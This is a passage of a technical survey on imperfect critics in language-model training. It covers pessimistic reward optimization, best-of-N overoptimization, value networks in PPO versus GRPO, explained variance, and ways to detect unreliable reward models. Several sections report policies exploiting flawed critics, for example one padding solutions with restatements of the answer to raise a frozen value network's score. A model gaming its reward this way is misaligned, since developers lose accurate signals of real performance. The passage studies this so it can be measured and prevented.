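The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. Of the $n$ comparisons, all but one are between A and B, and one is between B and C. Although C is better, a noisy judge prefers B 27% of the time. When that happens, training gives the first feature a positive weight, and a policy that simply maximizes the fitted reward chooses A or B instead of D. More comparisons between A and B can't correct the mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy's average shortfall from the best response stays above 0.1 for every $n$.

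Whether this counts as harm depends on the reference policy. If it produced all four responses equally often, its average reward would be −0.45, and always choosing A would be a large loss. If it produced only A and B, equally often, always choosing A would be a slight gain.

Zhu and colleagues' solution is *pessimism*, which means optimizing a lower estimate of the reward, reduced where the critic has seen little data. Their algorithm considers every set of weights within the error bound of the fitted ones. It evaluates each policy using the weights that are worst for that policy, then returns the policy with the best worst case. This amounts to maximizing

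$$\hat\theta \cdot u_\pi - f\,\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}u_\pi\rVert, \qquad u_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi] - v.$$

Here $f$ is the error bound, $\Sigma$ is the average of the products of feature differences in the data, and $v$ is a fixed point of comparison. The penalty is large if a policy changes features that the data hardly tested. In the example, it is large for A and B because only one comparison tested the first feature. It is small for D, even though D was never compared with anything, because the comparisons between A and B measure the second feature. The algorithm's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

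Setting $v$ to the reference policy's average features ensures that the new policy's true reward is no lower than the reference policy's, as long as the true weights lie within the error bound. This is because the reference policy then has $u_\pi = 0$ and a worst case of zero, and the algorithm returns a policy whose worst case is at least as good. With too few comparisons, every change to the policy has a negative worst case, so the algorithm keeps the reference policy. The number of comparisons needed before it accepts a change with true gain $g$ is roughly proportional to $d\,\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}u_\pi\rVert^2/g^2$.

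This guarantee requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the chosen features. For reward models that aren't linear in their weights, Zhu and colleagues' error bound includes a term that doesn't disappear as $n$ grows, and developers can't always run the algorithm directly. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a practical approximation of it.

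### Why a large N hurts

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the critic as given and ask how best to use it. For one prompt, they measure its mean-squared error on the reference policy's responses:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(s(y) - r_{\text{true}}(y))^2\big].$$

They also measure *coverage*, which describes how well the reference policy's responses represent those of another policy $\pi$:

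$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

A larger $C_\pi$ means worse coverage. If the reference policy is right a quarter of the time and $\pi$ produces only the reference policy's correct answers, in the same relative proportions, $C_\pi$ is 4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the critic's average error on $\pi$'s responses is at most $\sqrt{C_\pi\,\varepsilon^2}$, so when $C_\pi$ is 100, the average error can be up to ten times $\varepsilon$.

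Huang and colleagues measure a method's shortfall from a good target policy with coverage $C$. They prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ in every case. For best-of-N, with rewards between 0 and 1 and N large enough, the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term shrinks because more draws make it more likely that at least one is as good as the target policy's responses. The second grows because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely, including responses that the critic greatly overrates. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score of 1, and the critic gives every other response its true reward, which is always below 1. The mean-squared error is only 0.0001, but best-of-100 returns a worthless response 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000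 does so 63% of the time.

Up to constants and logarithms, the best N is $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which gives a shortfall of $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. With $C = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shortfall is about 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the best possible method. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of N avoids this slower rate.

These results suggest much more caution than the logarithmic law does. If $\varepsilon^2$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, as Zhu and colleagues' bound would suggest for a linear critic, a hundred times as many comparisons raise the best N by a factor of only 4.6, compared with a hundredfold increase in the useful N in the ceiling table. The ceiling assumes the policy makes perfect use of the data, whereas Huang and colleagues allow the critic's errors to fall in the worst possible places. The right N for a real critic probably lies between the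 two.

Best-of-N does better if no response is much more likely under the target policy than under the reference policy. If the largest ratio of target to reference probability is $C_\infty$, an N of about $C_\infty\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comes close to the best possible rate. For tasks with right and wrong answers, $C_\infty$ equals $C$ when the target is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. In the example with $C = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 18 draws would then be enough, again ignoring constants.

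### Pessimism and its price

Best-of-N uses one number to control both how many responses to consider and how strongly to favor high scores. Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates them. It aims for the policy

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{s(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\beta$ sets the caution and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm works as follows:

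1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the $\lambda$ for which the weights $\max\{0, (s(y)-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1 over these responses.
3. Go through the responses in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.02. Then $\lambda$ is 0.8, so the algorithm returns only responses in the top fifth, and the best response becomes at most ten times as likely as before. Increasing N doesn't change this limit, whereas best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely.

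The policy $\pi_\beta$ maximizes the average score minus $\beta(C_\pi - 1)/2$. The method is pessimistic because this penalty grows with the coverage $C_\pi$, which limits how much the critic can overrate a policy's responses. With the right $\beta$, the shortfall is on the order of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, the best possible rate. Choosing that $\beta$ requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon$, but for any fixed $\beta$ the guarantee still holds as N increases.

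Huang and colleagues compared the algorithm with best-of-N at N = 8,192, using four critics. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on grade-school math problems, relative to the reference policy. The weak critic is OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, and the strong one is ARMO-RM, the largest of the four.

| Policy | Weak critic, best-of-N | Weak critic, pessimism | Strong critic, best-of-N | Strong critic, pessimism |
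|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the weak critic, best-of-N had passed the break-even point for every policy. Pessimism prevented the loss, though for the two Phi models the gain was indistinguishable from zero. With the strong critic, pessimism gained less than best-of-N, most clearly for Mistral-7B. On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined, this critic's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so more draws could only help. But pessimism gained more for Phi-3-Mini on a harder set of math problems, 26.7% compared with 21.7% for best-of-N.

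The comparison also somewhat favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report its results for the best $\beta$ but keep N fixed for best-of-N. They note that best-of-N performs about as well if N is properly tuned. Pessimism's main advantage is therefore that it limits how poor the results can be when a developer doesn't know the right N.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this method is too conservative because it limits all departures from the reference policy, even where the critic is unlikely to be wrong. They instead train a small network to predict the critic's internal features on the policy's usual responses, then subtract the network's prediction error from each response's score as a penalty. This error tends to be larger for unusual responses. Computing this penalty requires no labels, which is a considerable advantage when comparisons are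 scarce.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on grade-school math problems and tested it with the same weak critic on three benchmarks. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512:

| Benchmark | Critic's score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder math | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
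| Varied hard reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar response worked better than any selection that used the critic's score. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the critic gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that didn't follow the required format, while the penalty favored a short, correct one that did. A more accurate predictor gave worse results, apparently because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

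The right amount of pessimism may also vary between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) show in *Best-of-Tails* that strong selection is better when high scores are rare, because a cautious rule then seldom returns an outstanding response. They recommend more caution when many responses score near the maximum. Their method estimates how common high scores are for each prompt and adjusts the selection rule to match. It generally did better than fixed rules on math, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But the estimate uses only the critic's scores, which can't show whether a rare high score is accurate.

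Extreme pessimism can make it impossible to tell good responses from bad ones. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a rule that gives each response the lowest reward consistent with the data. In one of its examples, both candidate responses score zero, so the rule can't identify a good one. Such ties are most likely when there are few comparisons and many reward functions still fit the data. A pessimistic method needs a fallback for these cases, and the reference policy is the natural choice.

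## When is a learned verifier or value network worse than none in reasoning tasks?

Falling back on the reference policy helps only if developers can tell when a critic is worse than none. Math problems are well suited to studying this because a program can check the final answer, which lets researchers measure true reward directly. Verifiers and value networks, the two most common critics in reasoning systems, give different results. Training a verifier on too few problems can be a poor use of the data. A poor value network usually just slows training, but it can train the policy toward the wrong behavior if the algorithm uses its predictions as rewards.

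### Verifiers trained on few problems

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems with written solutions, including 7,500 for training. They compared two ways of using the training problems, with GPT-3 models of 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The first was plain fine-tuning, with 20 passes over the written solutions and a single answer to each test problem. The second added a verifier:

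1. Fine-tune the model for only two passes.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution by whether its final answer is correct.
3. Train a verifier of the same size with one pass over these labeled solutions.
4. For each test problem, have the model write 100 solutions and return the one the verifier scores highest.

When trained on small subsets of the training problems, the verifier did worse than plain fine-tuning. With more problems it overtook fine-tuning, and the 175-billion-parameter verifier did so with fewer problems than the 6-billion-parameter one. With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

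Cobbe and colleagues think that verifiers trained on little data memorize the correct answers before they learn to recognize sound reasoning. At 100 solutions per problem, 500 problems would provide 50,000 labeled solutions but only 500 correct final answers.

The poor results on small subsets show that fine-tuning alone was a better use of the problems, but not that selecting with the verifier did harm. A verifier that had learned nothing would return a random sample from a model with two passes of fine-tuning. The baseline had 20 passes and answered without random sampling, and Cobbe and colleagues found that single-answer accuracy kept rising with more passes. They stopped the sampled model at two because its solutions became less varied after that, which would leave the verifier less to choose from. A useless verifier would therefore probably lose to plain fine-tuning even if selecting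 with it did no harm.

The evidence is clearer that selecting from too many solutions hurts accuracy, even with the full training set. The 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose until the verifier had 400 solutions to choose from, then fell, as often happens with best-of-N at large N. Taking a vote among several top-ranked solutions improved the results. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

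The verifiers in these experiments predicted correctness after every token of a solution, so they were also value networks. Cobbe and colleagues compared them with verifiers that made one prediction at the end. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but performed better in the end, and it was still improving late in training, when the end-of-solution verifier had begun to overfit. They suggest that predicting throughout a solution forces the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of just recognizing the final answer. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, brought the end-of-solution verifier to about the same level as the token-level one, which supports the view that overfitting had limited its performance.

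### What a bad value network does to training

In reinforcement learning, a value network has a different job from a verifier's. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training language models, uses it to judge whether a solution turned out better than expected. Let $s_t$ be the problem together with the solution so far, $a_t$ the next token, and $G$ the reward at the end, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The true value $V(s_t)$ is the policy's probability of success from that point. The network predicts $\hat V(s_t) = V(s_t) + e(s_t)$, where $e$ is its error. In the simplest version, training moves the policy's weights in the average direction of

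$$\nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\,\big(G - \hat V(s_t)\big).$$

The gradient gives the change in weights that makes the token more likely. The difference in brackets, called the *advantage*, determines whether to make that change and how strongly. The value network here is only a baseline. Its contribution to the average update is proportional to

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a|s_t)\,\hat V(s_t) = \hat V(s_t)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a|s_t) = 0,$$

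because the probabilities of all possible tokens always add up to 1. However wrong the network is, it doesn't change the average direction of training, so it adds no bias.

A value network's errors can add noise to the training signal. Suppose the reward is $G = V(s_t) + \varepsilon$, where $V(s_t)$ is the true value of the state and $\varepsilon$ is the luck in the rest of the solution. If the network's estimate is off by $e(s_t)$, the advantage is $\varepsilon - e(s_t)$, and its variance is $\text{Var}(\varepsilon) + \text{Var}(e)$ when luck and error are independent. With a reward of 0 or 1 and an even chance of success, $\text{Var}(\varepsilon)$ is 0.25. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 add 0.09, so training needs roughly a third more samples to estimate the policy gradient equally well. If the standard deviation is 1, it needs about five times as many.

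*Bootstrapping* means replacing the actual reward with the network's own prediction for a later state. In its simplest form, the advantage becomes $\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$. This removes most of the randomness but adds the network's error $e(s_{t+1})$, which doesn't cancel because it depends on the chosen token. Suppose two possible next steps both lead to success half the time, but the network gives one of them a value of 0.7. Training will then favor that step even though it is no better, and more samples from the policy won't correct this unless they also improve the network.

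PPO usually mixes actual rewards with predictions, using a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Working through its formula, the network's errors change the advantage by

$$-e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 1}\lambda^{k-1}e(s_{t+k}).$$

The first term is baseline error, which is harmless. The second causes the bias and disappears at $\lambda = 1$. For a token 100 steps from the end, the actual reward has weight $\lambda^{100}$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ this is 0.6%, so nearly all of that token's training signal comes from the network's predictions. Recent work on reasoning often sets $\lambda = 1$ for this reason.

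Even then, the guarantee covers only the average update. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the critic's errors don't cancel exactly in a finite batch. PPO also limits how far each token's probability can move. Whether the limit applies depends on the sign of the advantage, which a bad prediction from the critic can reverse.

### Why many developers dropped the value network

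GRPO computes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same problem, so it doesn't need a value network. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) also uses a group, but compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others. That average doesn't depend on the solution itself, so it adds no bias. GRPO's average includes the solution's own reward, which, with $K$ attempts, multiplies the average update by $1 - 1/K$ without changing its direction. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much weight each problem gets. Both methods give every token in a solution the same advantage, even when the early steps are correct and a later one is wrong.

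A good value network should improve training by identifying which steps in a solution mattered. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested whether value networks do this. They trained models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy complete it 256 times and counted the successes.

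For most of training on MATH, the larger model's value network was close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. At first, few of its predictions were within 0.05 of the estimated true value, and this share rose only to 65%. Its errors also grew over the course of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the network had memorized typical openings, which resemble one another, and couldn't generalize to the more varied later steps.

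VinePPO replaces PPO's value network with direct estimates. During training, it has the policy complete each partial solution nine times and uses the average reward as that partial solution's value. These estimates are noisy but unbiased, so VinePPO can compare the values of successive steps without the bias of ordinary bootstrapping. It achieved higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models and on both sets of problems. Each training step took up to five times as long with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger. These results show that accurate values help and that PPO's value network wasn't providing them.

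The same measurements help explain why methods with a uniform advantage work as well as they do. Most steps in a solution barely changed its chance of success, so there was often little difference between steps for a value network to find.

### Explained variance

Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked that their value networks weren't simply undertrained. They used *explained variance*, the standard measure of a value network's quality:

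$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - \hat V)}{\text{Var}(G)}.$$

Predicting every reward perfectly gives a score of 1, and predicting the same number every time gives 0. The networks could hardly tell good steps from bad ones, yet they scored high, between 0.7 and 0.9.

When problems differ in difficulty, a value network can have high explained variance without distinguishing between the steps of a solution. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A network that recognizes only which kind of problem it has been given leaves 0.0475 of the total variance of 0.25 unexplained, so its explained variance is 0.81. But it gives every step of a solution the same value, and the average reward over a group of solutions to the same problem would provide the same information without a network.

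Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, avoid this problem by computing explained variance separately for each problem, across attempts at it. If the network's errors are independent of luck, the definition becomes

$$\text{EV} = \frac{\text{Var}(V) - \text{Var}(e)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

A constant baseline for a problem, such as the group average, leaves the variance of the true values, $\text{Var}(V)$, in the advantage, while the network leaves the variance of its errors, $\text{Var}(e)$. Explained variance, $1 - \text{Var}(e)/\text{Var}(V)$, is therefore positive exactly when the network leaves less noise than the group average would, and negative when the network is worse than none. It ignores constant errors, so a network that is 0.5 too high everywhere has the same explained variance as a perfect one, although many algorithms correct for this by subtracting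 the batch average from the advantages.

Pan and colleagues tested explained variance on two games, with a 3-billion-parameter language model as the policy. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps of PPO. During this period, updates were unusually large and the success rate was low and unstable. In FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, they added random noise to the predictions of a fully trained value network. Performance worsened as the noise increased. Training collapsed completely when the noise had a standard deviation of 10, compared with an average value of about 0.5.

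Two remedies for the early period worked in both games. The first was a warm-up that trained the value network alone for 200 steps before the policy started to change. The second used the group average for the first 25 or 50 steps. Pan and colleagues' own algorithm, EVPO, extends the second remedy to the whole of training by using the group average for any group of attempts where explained variance is zero or negative, and the value network otherwise. Of the thresholds they tried between −0.2 and 0.2, zero gave the best results. However, a small group gives only a rough estimate of explained variance, and they have no proof of how often the rule chooses correctly.

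### Values that are too flat

Li, Yan and colleagues found that newer models have the same weakness Kazemnejad and colleagues reported, and named it *value flattening*. The policy's true chance of success can jump or drop sharply within a solution while the value network's prediction hardly changes. As PPO training went on, the network got better at separating correct from incorrect solutions, but its predictions varied less within each solution.

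They trace part of the problem to the network's training target. With $\lambda = 1$, every token in a solution has the same target, the final reward $G$. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average over the solution's $T$ tokens, then the squared error is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - G)^2 = (\bar v - G)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the solution, so the loss penalizes any change from one step to the next. Neighboring tokens also produce nearly identical updates because they share almost all of the preceding text.

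With unlimited data, this penalty would do no harm. Solutions that pass through a state with a 90% chance of success would have an average reward of 0.9, which is also the prediction with the smallest squared error. But a network almost never receives the same partial solution twice, and a batch of 512 solutions with 5,000 tokens each provides about 2.5 million targets but only 512 outcomes. I therefore think flattening results largely from too little data. This explanation fits the FrozenLake experiments by Li, Yan and colleagues, in which predictions became flatter and less accurate as the grid grew while the amount of training stayed the same.

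They instead train the network at only three points in each solution, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth near the end of very long solutions. This reduced the error in the shape of the predicted values by 11% to 36%, depending on the point in the solution. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy on seven math benchmarks rose from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%. Their explanation seems incomplete, however, because training at three random points gave only 36.6%. Random points should weaken the penalty just as much, and they would rarely be close together in a long solution.

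### Critics that reason before scoring

A conventional value network reads a partial solution and outputs a number in a single pass. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this limits what it can learn. Predicting success may require working through the rest of the problem, and complexity theory suggests that a network with a fixed number of layers can't do this in one pass for every problem. Because the theory concerns worst cases, they also trained conventional value networks of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed policy, ten times at each size. The larger networks were hardly more accurate, and results varied widely between runs.

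Their alternative is a *generative critic*, a language model that writes out its reasoning before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because the value of a partial solution depends on who has to finish it. Generative critics were more accurate at every size, improved as they got larger, and varied less between runs. The table shows how often each critic chose the best of several possible next segments of a solution:

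| Segments to choose from | Chance | Conventional value network | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The effect on the policy was smaller. After 200 training steps with an 8-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 51.9% with the generative critic. GRPO averaged 50.0% over three runs, and PPO with a warmed-up conventional network averaged 50.9%, with a best run of 51.2%. Shan and colleagues report only one run with the generative critic, so its lead over the conventional network could be partly luck. The generative critic also needed 2.1 times as much computation per step as PPO and about 3.8 times as much as GRPO. The comparison doesn't show whether GRPO would catch up given the same computation.

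### Was the value network to blame for instability?

Developers also abandoned value networks because PPO often broke down when training on long solutions. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) blame the size of the policy updates rather than the value network. They reviewed 74 of their own training runs and counted a run as a failure if the randomness of the policy's outputs collapsed or grew out of control. With several updates per batch of solutions, 23 of 29 runs failed. With one update per batch, 8 of 45 failed, but none of the 25 runs with the largest batches (1,024 solutions) did.

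The runs weren't a controlled experiment, since they also differed in starting policy, maximum length and reward. They show that PPO with a value network can train stably for hundreds of steps, but this doesn't show that the network's predictions are useful, because an uninformative baseline could be just as stable if the updates were small enough.

### A frozen value network as the only reward

Li, Li and colleagues used a value network as a verifier. They trained it during 800 steps of ordinary PPO on math problems, with 563,200 graded solutions, and its explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55. They then froze the network and continued training a 4-billion-parameter policy with the network's predictions as the only reward.

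The network had learned more than the difficulty of the problems. Given one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, it scored the correct one higher about 84% of the time, compared with 58% for a rule that prefers the shorter solution. But it needed most of a solution to make this distinction. From the first 256 tokens, it could predict very well which problems the policy would solve, but it was near chance at telling correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem.

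When a value network is used as the reward rather than as a baseline, its errors can steer the policy. In this case the network scored longer solutions lower even when they were equally correct. With its raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its solutions by 73% within 100 steps, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. Correcting the score for length helped only for a while. In the most successful run, accuracy on 30 competition problems rose from about 21% to 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of PPO with a true verifier. It then fell to 16.2%, below where it started, as the policy filled its solutions with restatements of the answer.

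The method that worked corrected the score for length and then turned it into a pass or fail, using 512 graded solutions to set the threshold. A policy gains nothing by raising its score further above the threshold. Three runs remained stable for more than 300 steps. Li, Li and colleagues tested one of them on four benchmarks, where it averaged 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for PPO with a true verifier. Both started from 40.0%, so there was little improvement to compare. The share of solutions that passed also drifted to about five points above the share that were correct.

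The method failed when the solutions no longer resembled the network's training data. Under a 1,024-token limit, only 0.7% of solutions were finished at the start of training, and just 21% of those that passed were correct. Training with this limit lowered accuracy on full-length solutions from 49.1% to 39.1%.

Freezing the network saved 107 GPU-hours per 300-step run, but preparing it took 939 GPU-hours. That preparation also produced the starting policy, but a developer who wanted only the network would need about nine runs to save as many GPU-hours as the preparation used.

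### Where value networks help

Three of the 2026 studies compared PPO directly with GRPO. The last column gives the result of each study's own improvement to PPO.

| Study and task | PPO | GRPO | Improved PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| Pan and colleagues, FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| Pan and colleagues, online shopping | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
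| Pan and colleagues, math | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |
| Li, Yan and colleagues, math, 4 billion parameters | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Li, Yan and colleagues, math, 8 billion parameters | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Shan and colleagues, math | 50.9% | 50.0% | 51.9% |

On math problems, ordinary PPO and GRPO score within two points of each other. The case against value networks is strongest here, mainly because they improve results so little for the computation and memory they need. Shan and colleagues estimate that GRPO needs only about 60% of PPO's computation per step, and Kazemnejad and colleagues put the extra memory for a 7-billion-parameter value network at 112 gigabytes.

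PPO has a large lead on the games and the shopping task, where the policy acts over several turns and one bad move can spoil an episode. A single advantage for the whole episode is a much cruder signal in that setting. VinePPO's direct estimates would be harder to use on such tasks because they require restarting from any intermediate point, which is easy with text but often impossible in other environments.

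The improved versions of PPO did best in every row, but each figure comes from the group that proposed the method. Pan and colleagues also report peak accuracy during training, measured on only 32 problems per task. All of these policies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

Value networks also need many graded solutions to be useful. Shan and colleagues trained a conventional network on about 200,000 before the policy started learning, and it was still not much better than chance at choosing among eight segments. A developer who can grade only a few thousand solutions would probably do better with a group average, which needs no training.

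## How can an unreliable critic be recognized?

Explained variance can expose a bad value network because the policy's attempts continually produce true rewards to compare with the network's predictions. A reward model for a quality such as helpfulness has no such source of true rewards, so its developer has to rely on less direct checks. Each of these checks detects only some of the failures caused by scarce data.

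| Check | Cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | A few hundred labels, usually already collected | A critic that has learned nothing or memorized its data |
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | New labels each time the policy changes | Also a critic that is accurate only near its training examples |
| Two-sample test for drift | Training a classifier, no labels | Outputs unlike the critic's training data, whether or not it misjudges them |
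| Disagreement among critics | Several training runs, no labels | Errors that differ from one critic to another |
| Signals inside the critic | Access to its internal activations, sometimes extra training | Unusual outputs, or known kinds of exploitation |

### Held-out accuracy

If a critic ranks a share $\hat a$ of $n$ held-out comparisons correctly, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is

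$$\hat a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}.$$

When a critic's accuracy on held-out comparisons is near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for 200 comparisons and 3 points for 1,000. If the accuracy is within that margin of 50%, the critic may have learned nothing. Much higher accuracy on the training comparisons is a sign of memorization, as is a high validation ratio for a discriminator. Testing on held-out comparisons from the same source can't identify a critic that is accurate only near its training examples.

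To test how well a critic's accuracy predicts the outcome of optimization, several groups have optimized a policy against many critics and compared the results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) built a test of 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, and used 113 reward models for best-of-16. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each of the ten in turn served as the gold reward model for the other nine.

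In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine reward models to select preferred and rejected responses to 8,000 prompts. They then trained a policy on each set of choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without reinforcement learning. Users of LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies against 13 reward models with RLOO and measured the gain with a gold reward model.

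| Study | Optimization | Correlation between critics' scores and results |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 0.77 |
| Shang and colleagues | RLOO | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N better than those of reinforcement learning, which makes sense because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores and stays close to the reference policy. Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 reward models. Reward models with very low scores on the paper's test tended to produce poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Policies were much worse when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy, or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. In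 those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all. These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out any later decline.

Shang and colleagues suggest that accuracy predicts so little partly because some ranking errors do no harm. If a critic misranks two outputs but scores both below the policy's average, training usually makes both rarer anyway. Other errors can even help. In one of their simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to produce the mediocre output than the best one, training on the true reward first concentrates on the mediocre output and stalls there. A critic that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 leads the policy directly to the best one. They therefore tried a version of accuracy that ignores errors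 where the worse outputs score below the policy's average. This version usually predicted results better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

Newer benchmarks may predict downstream performance better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge responses for individual users, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

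A correlation can rank critics without showing whether any of them improves on the reference policy. Frick and colleagues included the untrained policy in their vote, where it had a rating of 1178. Five of the nine reward models raised the rating to between 1189 and 1216. The other four left it between 1172 and 1176, which is indistinguishable from no change. All nine were popular and scored well on the original RewardBench, and one of the four that made no clear difference had 340 billion parameters. Among the nine, models with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results.

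Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor in that experiment, and a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy. But with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is consistent with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95.

### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

A developer can detect a critic that is accurate only near its training examples by drawing pairs of outputs from the current policy, having people compare them, and counting how often the critic scores the preferred output higher. The covariance condition also supports this check, because further optimization helps only if better outputs from the current policy tend to score higher.

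In Gans's example with three outputs, the critic ranks 92% of pairs correctly under the reference policy. By my calculation, accuracy falls to 20% by the time the true reward peaks. The policy has almost stopped producing output B, which the critic rightly scores far below A, so most of the remaining pairs compare A with C, and the critic ranks those wrongly. Accuracy drops below 50% when the policy has made about 95% of its possible gain, so the check would give a slightly early warning. This happens because the few pairs that the critic still ranks correctly have the largest differences in score.

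*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows how much a reward model's accuracy can depend on where the outputs come from. A reward model trained only on responses from a public dataset was right on 76% of pairs from that dataset but only 59% of pairs from the policy. One trained only on the policy's outputs was right on 63% of the dataset pairs and 66% of the policy pairs. Reward models that did well on the dataset but badly on the policy's outputs trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimization.

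But accuracy on the policy's outputs was also a weak predictor by itself, partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores barely varied. The average of accuracy and score variance correlated at 0.94 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts. Computing the variance requires no labels, so it is worth doing alongside measuring accuracy.

Wen and colleagues found less benefit from testing on the policy's own outputs. Replacing a benchmark's original responses with these outputs lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. Their reward models had all trained on the same responses and differed only in label noise, so there was probably little mismatch to detect.

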